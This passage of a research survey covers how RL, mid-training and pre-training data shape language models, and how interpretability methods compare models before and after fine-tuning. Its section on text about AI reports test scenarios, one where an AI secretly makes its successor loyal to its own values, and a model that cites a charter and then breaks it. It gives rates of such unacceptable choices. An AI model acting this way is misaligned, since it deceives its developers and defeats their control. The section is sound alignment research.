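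They also fine-tuned the model on only its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving and produced many more invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a bad step alongside the useful ones, and this kind of fine-tuning trains the model to repeat both. GRPO can also suppress steps that are common in failed attempts.

This is strong evidence for a real gain, although the new methods consist entirely of familiar parts. The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a model pre-trained on ordinary text. On a task of simplifying logical circuits, RL enabled it to find short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

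### How pre-training affects what RL can add

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess, which let them vary the amounts of pre-training and RL across many models. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on moves from human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. For RL, they gave the models chess puzzles and rewarded them only if every move in the solution was right.

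A model's pre-training loss predicted its pass@1 after RL very well. The rank correlation was 0.93 in strength with little RL and 0.99 with a great deal. The researchers summarise the results in a formula:

$$R = f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

$R$ is pass@1 after RL, $L$ is the pre-training loss, and $C$ is the computation spent on RL, relative to a fixed amount $C_0$. Each tenfold increase in $C$ adds $g$ to the score, and $g$ rises with the number of pre-training tokens $T$ and, less strongly, with the number of weights $N$. The same amount of RL improves the score more after longer pre-training, so the final score doesn't divide into one part due to pre-training and another due to RL. The formula fits only the range before scores level off, but the researchers found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-weight language model that they trained on mathematics.

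The best split of computation between pre-training and RL depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-weight model, the RL share that gave the highest pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, more pre-training raised pass@1 more than starting RL earlier did. In the larger models, RL hardly changed pass@16, and further pre-training often raised it more.

Shen, Li and colleagues then tested the simplest form of sharpening, in which RL raises all of a model's probabilities to the same power and rescales them:

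$$p_{\text{RL}}(\text{move})\propto p_{\text{SFT}}(\text{move})^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, a move that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable, but the order of the moves never changes. This rule fit the results only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose.

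A model would usually find a move with a probability just under 5% within 64 attempts, so such a move is still within reach. But a puzzle can require several such moves in a row. If three correct moves each have a probability of 5%, the model plays all three in one attempt out of 8,000. If RL raises each probability to 50%, the model succeeds in one attempt out of eight. By making individual moves more likely, RL can thus make whole solutions practical that the earlier model would almost never have produced.

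### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

An RL-trained model often predicts the same next token as its base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement from RL comes from the positions where the two models' predictions differ. They used Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems, on which RL had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In their experiment, the software compared the two models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If they differed, it used the RL model's token. Otherwise it sampled a token from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet pass@1 reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the RL model's gain over the base model. With only 120 problems, the true share of the gain recovered could be anywhere from 77% to over 100%.

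Every answer from this combination began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. When the researchers made the base model start with that word and then continue alone, pass@1 rose to 13.2%, accounting for 35% of the gain. This part of the improvement probably comes from an ability that the base model already had and the word brings out.

The later tokens contributed more, and no simple rule could replace them. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before it checked a result, while the base model rarely wrote it. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" where the RL model tended to lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. In the successful answers that the researchers examined, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words.

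This experiment measures how often the two models' choices differ, not how much RL changed the model's computation, so the small share of borrowed tokens doesn't show that RL taught the model little. The RL model had to process the whole text at every position to determine whether to change a token and what to put there. An early change also affects everything after it. Answers from the combined models averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the base model's 3,248, although the base model wrote nearly all of those tokens.

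Combining the models also kept more of the base model's variety, as separate runs with many more attempts showed:

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The RL model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, as it did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. The combination's lead over the RL model is unlikely to be due to chance, though its lead over the base model might be. Many of the RL model's choices are evidently useful even in solutions it would rarely write itself, and its own pass@256 doesn't measure this.

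### Agent tasks

Searching a large collection of documents or operating a shopping website takes many steps, and pre-training data contain few examples of either. If RL adds abilities mainly where pre-training left gaps, it should add more in these tasks than in school mathematics. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports such a gain for document search. The developers started from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that was already post-trained, and used RL to teach it to search documents and answer questions about them.

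On a task that requires reports on biomedical research, three rounds of training raised the best score among $k$ attempts for every $k$ up to 16. The trained model's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. The second task was to find a person or thing that fits several clues. For this task, the researchers trained the model only on questions that it sometimes answered correctly in 16 attempts. After training, it could answer 37.2% of the questions it had previously failed every time at least some of the time, even though none of these were in the training set.

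Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and the crossovers in mathematics often came only after tens or hundreds of attempts. But *KARL* also identifies a specific skill that improved. When a search grows too long, the model has to summarise what it has found so far, and RL trained this step along with the searching. Better summaries accounted for most of the gain on the second task, where the starting model scored 0.44 and the trained model 0.57. The score was 0.54 when the starting model searched and the trained model wrote the summaries, but only 0.46 when the trained model searched and the starting model wrote them.

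In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of agent tasks. They gave the base models a simple prompt and more tolerant software for reading their commands. The post-trained models usually did better on the first attempt, but the base models often overtook them within 128 attempts. On a simulated shopping site, Google's Gemma 4 base model with 31 billion weights completed over 85% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained version.

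The post-trained model was more consistent in both success and failure. It completed 26% of the shopping tasks every time, up from none for the base model, but the share it never completed rose from 12.4% to 44%. This comparison covers all of the developers' post-training, so RL may not have caused the whole change. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have put the post-trained versions at a disadvantage. Still, they found that RL on a single agent task had a similar downside, so agent tasks are not a reliable exception to sharpening.

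### Conditions that reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of problem. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that studies of standard mathematics and programming find sharpening because pre-training has already covered those subjects well. Given enough attempts, a base model can then solve most of the problems it will ever solve, and RL mainly makes it succeed more often. Studies that find real gains mostly use problems that are deeper than those in pre-training or that require combinations of steps the model has never seen together.

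RL also needs intermediate problems that the model can sometimes solve, because otherwise GRPO has no successful attempts to strengthen. In the arithmetic experiments, these problems were only slightly deeper than the familiar ones. In the letter puzzles, 60% of the training problems were solvable with single rules, and the model practiced on these before the shortcuts appeared.

Even when both conditions hold, the result can depend on how long training continues and how many attempts the researchers allow. If training continues on problems the model already solves, the model can lose rare solutions faster than it gains new ones. The number of attempts at which the base model overtakes the post-trained one also varies with model size. On the shopping tasks, Oh and colleagues put it at about three for the 31-billion-weight Gemma model and more than 128 for the 4-billion-weight version.

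These conditions don't fully explain the agent results, because pre-training presumably covers shopping websites no better than document searches. The experiments differ in their starting models, training and number of attempts, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

To see what RL did to a particular model, a developer can compare it with the starting checkpoint on each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained model no longer can, alongside the final score. Identifying these problems requires many attempts at each problem and access to both checkpoints.

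## How earlier training data shapes and limits later training

Two checkpoints can score almost the same on a developer's tests and still respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pre-trained model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, between 0.1% and 1% of what the model had already seen. After identical instruction tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. After the same preference training or the same reinforcement learning, they differed widely. Safety text in the final 500 million tokens gave a model some protection during this later training, but the same text earlier in pre-training did not.

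The effect of a fine-tuning stage therefore depends partly on earlier training data, and many developers now choose that data with the later stages in mind.

### Mid-training

In mid-training, the developer keeps training the model to predict the next token but changes the mix of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ingredients: high-quality general text, mathematics, code, questions with answers, instructions and long documents. Other language models write much of this material, for example by turning web pages into questions and answers. Developers keep ordinary text in the mix so the model doesn't lose its general abilities. For Llama 3, Meta used a mix of 30% new data and 70% data from its normal pre-training mix. The learning rate often falls quickly during this stage, so the weights settle while the model trains on the best data.

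In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) put mid-training at 2% to 20% of total training. Developers don't agree on what the term covers. According to Tu and colleagues, Phi-3.5's developers use it for adding languages and long documents, while OLMo 2's developers use it for lowering the learning rate on selected data.

Mid-training uses some of the same kinds of data as fine-tuning, which makes general training harder to distinguish from training for particular tasks. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which instructions made up only about 1% of the training samples, yet the model needed much less instruction tuning afterward. Some developers add such material even earlier. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Nemotron 3 Nano, whose pre-training data included examples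 in the style of supervised fine-tuning. If a base model has already had this kind of training, comparing it with the finished model will understate how much the developer taught it for particular tasks.

To find out when mid-training helps, Liu and colleagues pre-trained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens. They trained some models only on ordinary web text. For others, they replaced part of the web text with specialised data from a certain point onwards. They then fine-tuned every model on the same four datasets. The table gives the 1-billion-weight model's loss (lower is better) on new examples from each dataset, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

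| Specialised data in the mix | Python code | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Assistant answers (LIMA) | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| 5% instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |

Specialised training on code or mathematics helped within the same domain but changed little else. The benefit was largest when the specialised data resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than web text did. Liu and colleagues measured this resemblance simply by comparing token frequencies, and in the smallest models it correlated with the benefit at 0.87.

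The right mid-training data also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model's loss on web text was 3.134 without mid-training and 3.018 with the mathematics mix. Liu and colleagues explain this with a limit on how much fine-tuning can raise the pre-training loss. If $P$ is the loss on pre-training text, $T$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and each step is small enough, then

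$$P(\theta_K)-P(\theta_0)\le-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla T(\theta_k)+c\,\eta\,\bigl(T(\theta_0)-T^*\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_K$ are the weights at the start of fine-tuning and after $K$ steps. The learning rate is $\eta$, $T^*$ is the lowest possible loss on the fine-tuning data, and $c$ depends on how sharply $P$ curves. The sum over the steps lowers the limit when the two gradients mostly agree, because steps that improve performance on the new task then also improve prediction of the old text. The last term is small if the model already predicts the fine-tuning data well, so mid-training on similar data shrinks it.

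This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that mid-training reduces forgetting. With the code mix, fine-tuning on mathematics left the loss on web text slightly higher, at 3.158.

Liu and colleagues also compared mixing in specialised data with switching to it completely. They trained two 160-million-weight models, one on a mix containing 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards and the other on code alone from 83 billion tokens onwards. After fine-tuning on Python, the mixed model had losses of 2.134 on Python and 5.079 on web text, compared with 2.219 and 5.369 for the other model. The mixed model did better with about half as much code, roughly 23 billion tokens against 45 billion. But it also started on code much earlier, so its advantage could come from mixing, timing or both.

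Another experiment separately varied when code entered the training data and how much of the mix it made up. A mix with 80% code gave the best results on Python when introduced after about 12 billion tokens, but did much worse than a mix with 10% code when introduced after 105 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network becomes less able to absorb a large change late in pre-training. They ran this experiment only on models with 70 and 160 million weights.

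### Mixing post-training data into pre-training

A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own use may erase some of what the original developer added in post-training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found that the developer can make these additions more durable by mixing some of the post-training data into pre-training, which they call *early exposure*.

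In the main experiments, the researchers trained a model with 135 million weights in three stages. They pre-trained it on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained it on up to 300 million tokens about music until it stopped improving. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens about chemistry. In some runs, they also included a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the music text in pre-training, where it made up at most about 3% of the data.

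After post-training, models with and without early exposure had almost the same loss on music, so a developer who tested them only then would have had no reason to prefer one to another. But after the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

Models with early exposure had seen the music text more often, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment using each piece only once, either in pre-training or in post-training. Moving more of the text into pre-training made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. Dividing the text between pre-training and post-training preserved the most music performance after further fine-tuning.

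Early exposure also helped with the other combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data tested at this size. It usually helped in models with 1 billion weights too, including when the post-training data was a modern mix of chat, code, mathematics and safety examples. But with FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure did not noticeably improve the balance between remembering the instructions and learning the new subject. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training or reinforcement learning might erase abilities gained through early exposure more easily or less easily.

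Feng and colleagues also tested a larger model, OLMo 2 7B. They took the version that had been through supervised fine-tuning, trained it further on chemistry, and then checked 50,000 of its supervised fine-tuning examples for forgetting. Among examples the model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot those already familiar to its base model about a quarter as much as the others. The researchers did not control what this model saw in pre-training, so the result is weaker evidence of cause than the small-model experiments.

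They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, whose output is $y=W_1W_2x$. Under their assumptions, the network treats each direction in the input separately and multiplies it by $ab$, where $a$ is a weight from one layer and $b$ a weight from the other. If the correct multiplier is $\beta$ and the inputs have variance $v$ in that direction, the loss is $v(ab-\beta)^2$, and its slopes are

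$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=2v(ab-\beta)b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2v(ab-\beta)a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both slopes are zero too, so training can't change either weight. If they are very small, they grow at a speed that depends on $v\beta$.

Suppose music text varies along one direction along which web and chemistry text do not vary. Without early exposure to music, $v$ is zero for this direction throughout pre-training, so the network never learns it. Post-training on music then has to change directions that all three kinds of text share, and the chemistry stage changes them again. If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the pre-training data, the direction has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta$ is large enough, the network learns the direction even when $\alpha$ is small. Post-training can then use this direction for music, and the chemistry stage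 does not change it because chemistry text does not vary along it.

In this linear model, post-training can never create a feature that pre-training left at zero, but real networks aren't so limited. Boursier and Flammarion proved that a network with a spare unit can learn a missing feature from fine-tuning data, though their proof assumes conditions that language models probably don't meet. The linear model explains why an ability with its own features may last longer, but it overstates how much depends on pre-training.

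### Abilities that are hard to add late

Adding some abilities in post-training may take too much training to be practical. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, describes an earlier experiment on a model whose pre-training data contained only error-free solutions to mathematics problems. The model had not learned to correct its own mistakes, and fine-tuning it with LoRA did not add this ability. Fine-tuning all the weights also failed unless it lasted about as long as pre-training.

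Allen-Zhu's newer experiments show that models can lack simple abilities. The experiments include 64 models with up to 8 billion weights, trained at Meta on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. One test gives three people's birth years, including "Ann was born in 1987", and then introduces three more people, each born in the same year as someone already named. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of" without writing any intermediate steps.

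Choosing at random among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time, and almost every model scored within five percentage points of that. The 8-billion-weight models of the standard *transformer* design, which uses attention, reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. When there was no extra text, all the models could repeat a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time, but they could not reliably combine two facts.

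Allen-Zhu did not post-train these models, so the test shows that pre-training can leave a basic ability almost undeveloped, but it does not show that the ability would be hard to add later. A model can also avoid the problem by first writing down that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, which splits one hard question into two easy ones. Allen-Zhu still recommends including reasoning examples from early in pre-training, so that the network can prepare for reasoning while it acquires knowledge.

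Akter and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Huang and colleagues, provide more direct support. They found that reasoning examples in pre-training brought benefits that the same examples could not fully provide when moved to post-training. Consistent with this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found in artificial arithmetic experiments that reinforcement learning could extend a model's reasoning to a new subject only if pre-training had covered that subject's basics.

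But more reasoning data in pre-training leaves less room for other data. Huang and colleagues studied this trade-off with an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, in which a small one-layer model had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. The training data included every possible step as a separate fact, but some steps never appeared in a worked chain. On chains that needed those steps, models trained on both facts and worked chains did better than models trained on either alone. The best share of separate facts generally rose with chain length. Longer chains use up more of the training budget, which leaves room for fewer facts unless the developer increases their share.

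### Very long pre-training

More pre-training usually gives a better base model, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) argues that it may also make the model harder to adapt. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, extended pre-training made models forget more during fine-tuning, especially on mathematics and code, which are least like web text. This matters particularly for small models, because developers often train them on far more text than recommended under the Chinchilla scaling law, as they did with Olmo 3 7B.

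Marek and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish also fits this pattern, since the tiny model with far longer pre-training was the one that lost English as it learned Spanish. In Shen, Li and colleagues' chess experiments, the same amount of reinforcement learning helped models more after longer pre-training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Springer and colleagues' work, because the chess experiments measured improvement on the new task, while Springer and colleagues studied the loss of old abilities. A model with longer pre-training could learn a new task better and still lose more of its old abilities.

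Liu and colleagues suggest that mid-training might prevent the problem by introducing specialised data before fine-tuning, but they did not vary the length of pre-training to test this.

### Text about AI in pre-training data

Earlier data can affect how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Pre-training data include many descriptions of AI systems, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deception. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may use these descriptions to predict what an assistant would do. If so, warnings about badly behaved AI could make a model more likely to behave badly.

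In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing language models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the amount and content of the text about AI in their training data. The default model used 500 billion tokens of web text for pre-training and 50 billion tokens for mid-training. For a second model, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out text about AI, about 9% of the pre-training data, and replaced it with repeats of the remaining text. For others, they left the web text unfiltered and added synthetic articles, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. This synthetic text made up about 1% of the tokens throughout training in the main versions, and appeared only near the end of training in others.

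They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable choice. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar material, and for each of these they had about 2,800 synthetic documents of each type describing similar situations. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for them.

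All the models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. The table shows how often the models made the unacceptable choice. The results after post-training are for the article scenarios, with and without a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The "final stage" was an extra billion tokens after mid-training, half of them synthetic.

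| Text about AI | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI added in final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
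| Good AI added in final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than filtering. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost nothing about AI in such situations. The improvement also carried over to the textbook scenarios, and much of it remained after post-training. With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, the default model made the unacceptable choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples throughout.

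The results for text about badly behaved AI are harder to explain. Adding it throughout training made the base model slightly worse on the article scenarios, but after post-training this model did better than the default, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the model is already familiar with it. That can't be the whole explanation, because models that saw such text only in mid-training or the final stage ended up worse than the default, at 42% to 43%. During mid-training, the model that had seen it from the start quickly began to choose better even though the bad examples continued, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. Their budget allowed only one training run for each kind of data, so some differences may be due to chance.

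The tests are also far simpler than real use. Each scenario is a single question with two options, so the answer shows which option the model gives a higher probability, not how it would act over a long task with access to tools. The synthetic documents closely matched the article scenarios. The textbook scenarios are a fairer test, but the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Fiction about kind and loyal AI characters helped much less when Tice and colleagues used it in place of the synthetic documents.

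The safety data in post-training mainly covered misuse and toxic language, so training aimed at deception or power-seeking might have reduced the differences between the models. Ai2's finished Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without any of these synthetic documents, made the unacceptable choice only 13.3% of the time with the same prompt. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

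These findings have encouraged developers to put descriptions of good behaviour into earlier training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes introducing an assistant's intended character from the first token, because pre-training covers a much wider range of situations than post-training. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers may not need to start so early. When models were tested after post-training, with the system prompt, 500 million synthetic tokens added in the final stage before post-training had worked about as well as 5 billion spread throughout.

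Evidence from more realistic tests is mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on documents that discuss how it should behave and why, before fine-tuning it on examples of that behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on how the documents explained the behaviour. In a report on the same work, Anthropic found that training on 41 million tokens of such documents before fine-tuning reduced harmful behaviour in agent tasks more than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

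OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects of training on documents about AI tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and more realistic chat and agent tests showed no clear improvement.

### Elasticity and the amount of data

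Further training can weaken what post-training added, and some researchers think that a model then drifts back towards its pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues (2025) call this tendency *elasticity* and explain it by the relative sizes of the pre-training and alignment datasets. Text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. If a model has to compress all its training data with limited capacity, keeping a good fit to a large dataset therefore saves more bits than keeping a good fit to a small one. New training should then worsen the fit to the smaller dataset more, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If there was 100 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should change about 100 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data.

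This explanation is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that abilities first introduced in pre-training were harder to erase. It is also consistent with Tice and colleagues' finding that the differences they observed survived post-training. However, the explanation treats training as if it kept balancing all the data the model had seen. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss only on the new data, so the old data do not directly influence its updates, however many tokens they contained.

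Tice and colleagues' base models also show that the order of the data matters. Adding 500 million synthetic tokens about good AI in the final stage reduced unacceptable choices to 0.9%, whereas spreading about 5.5 billion throughout training reduced them only to 9.2%, so the amount of data was not decisive.

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk could be motivated either to hire the cheapest crew or to follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. They then tested it on assignments where the motives conflicted, and the model followed the charter 90%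 of the time.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The new examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, less than 0.05% of the number used in mid-training. They had so much influence partly because all the other examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 favored one over the other. They also showed the exact task, whereas much of the mid-training text only described it.

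Switching the motives gave a similar but smaller effect. A model mid-trained on profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and a 2% share of charter-following examples reduced this to 46%. Profit-seeking is common in ordinary text, so part of the larger fall in the charter model may have been a drift back towards pre-training, as elasticity would predict. Such a drift can't explain why the profit-seeking model changed too. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the task is artificial, but the pattern also appeared in two smaller models.

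Mid-training was also a weak substitute for examples of the intended behaviour. The charter had seven rules, and in a separate experiment the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of only five. Mid-training on the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two rules from 19% to 53% of cases, but raised the rate of a 27-billion-weight Gemma model only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the mid-training documents that showed these two rules in action with general descriptions.

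Even when later training changed the model's choices, it did not erase what the model had learned about the charter. After training that included the 2% of conflicting examples, the model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Baines and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on another Gemma model that wrote out its reasoning. This model often used the charter to narrow down the candidates, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in mid-training, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

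## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Baines and colleagues' experiments with the charter showed that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving much of its earlier learning in place. To find out what changes and what stays, researchers run the same text through the network before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations, or they move parts of one version into the other.

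### Superposition

An activation with two numbers is a point on a plane, and one with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A *feature* is a direction in that space that stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a character trait. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, then add up the products.

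Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but has to represent three topics: French, cooking and law. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_{\text{French}}=(1,\ 0),\quad f_{\text{cooking}}=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\quad f_{\text{law}}=(-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Multiplying any two of these directions in the same way gives an overlap of −0.5. If fine-tuning adds one unit along the French direction, the French reading rises by 1 and the cooking and law readings each fall by 0.5. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings always do too, and any change to the activation that raises one reading must lower at least one of the others.

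The layer can still work most of the time. A text about French alone gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later step that ignores negative values recovers the right topic. A French recipe involves two features and gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both topics register at half strength. Overlapping features therefore work best if they rarely occur together.

*Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. In a real network the overlaps can be small, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, whose activations contain 1,152 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. Moving an activation along one feature would then hardly affect any other single feature, but could slightly affect thousands.

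### The dispute over neurons

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain, and much of the evidence concerns *neurons*. Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons as well as attention heads. Each neuron computes one number, uses it to scale a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to the activations. Early researchers found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain this, since a network with too few neurons might have to represent unrelated things with the same neurons.

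Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire worked on that early research and now thinks the field misread it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are understandable. Preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, suggested that about 90% have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Some jobs that look unrelated grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on the minimum activation strength counted and on how one job is defined.

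The following month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

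In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some had several.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons.

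If Cammarata is right, researchers can see what fine-tuning changed by comparing the model before and after, neuron by neuron, which would greatly help them identify a learned property. Changing that property without changing others would still be difficult. A developer who weakened the "John" neuron to stop a model from naming the password cracker John the Ripper would also make it worse at naming John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

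Features can also overlap even when individual neurons have clear roles. The neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model outnumber the few thousand dimensions of the activations they all add to, so their outputs can't all be at right angles. As with attention heads, we can know what a neuron does without knowing which stage of training gave it that role.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who expect superposition usually try to undo it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. If $x$ is the activation, a basic version computes the feature readings $c$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

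$$c=\max(0,\ Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{\top}c$$

Each row of $M$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ adjusts how easily each feature becomes active. Training finds both by lowering

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large readings, which pushes most of them to zero. If the rows of $M$ are the three topic directions from the earlier example and $b$ is zero, a text about French gives readings of (1, 0, 0), and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation exactly from them.

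The extra network may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as these learned features do.

Researchers can study fine-tuning by training an autoencoder on the original model, then applying it unchanged to the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. They often compare the results by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

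*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks and compared each with the original, using autoencoders from Google with up to 262,144 features. The table gives the similarities at the end of training in an early and a late layer of the model's 26, for the three larger tasks, which had 2,000 training examples each.

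| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
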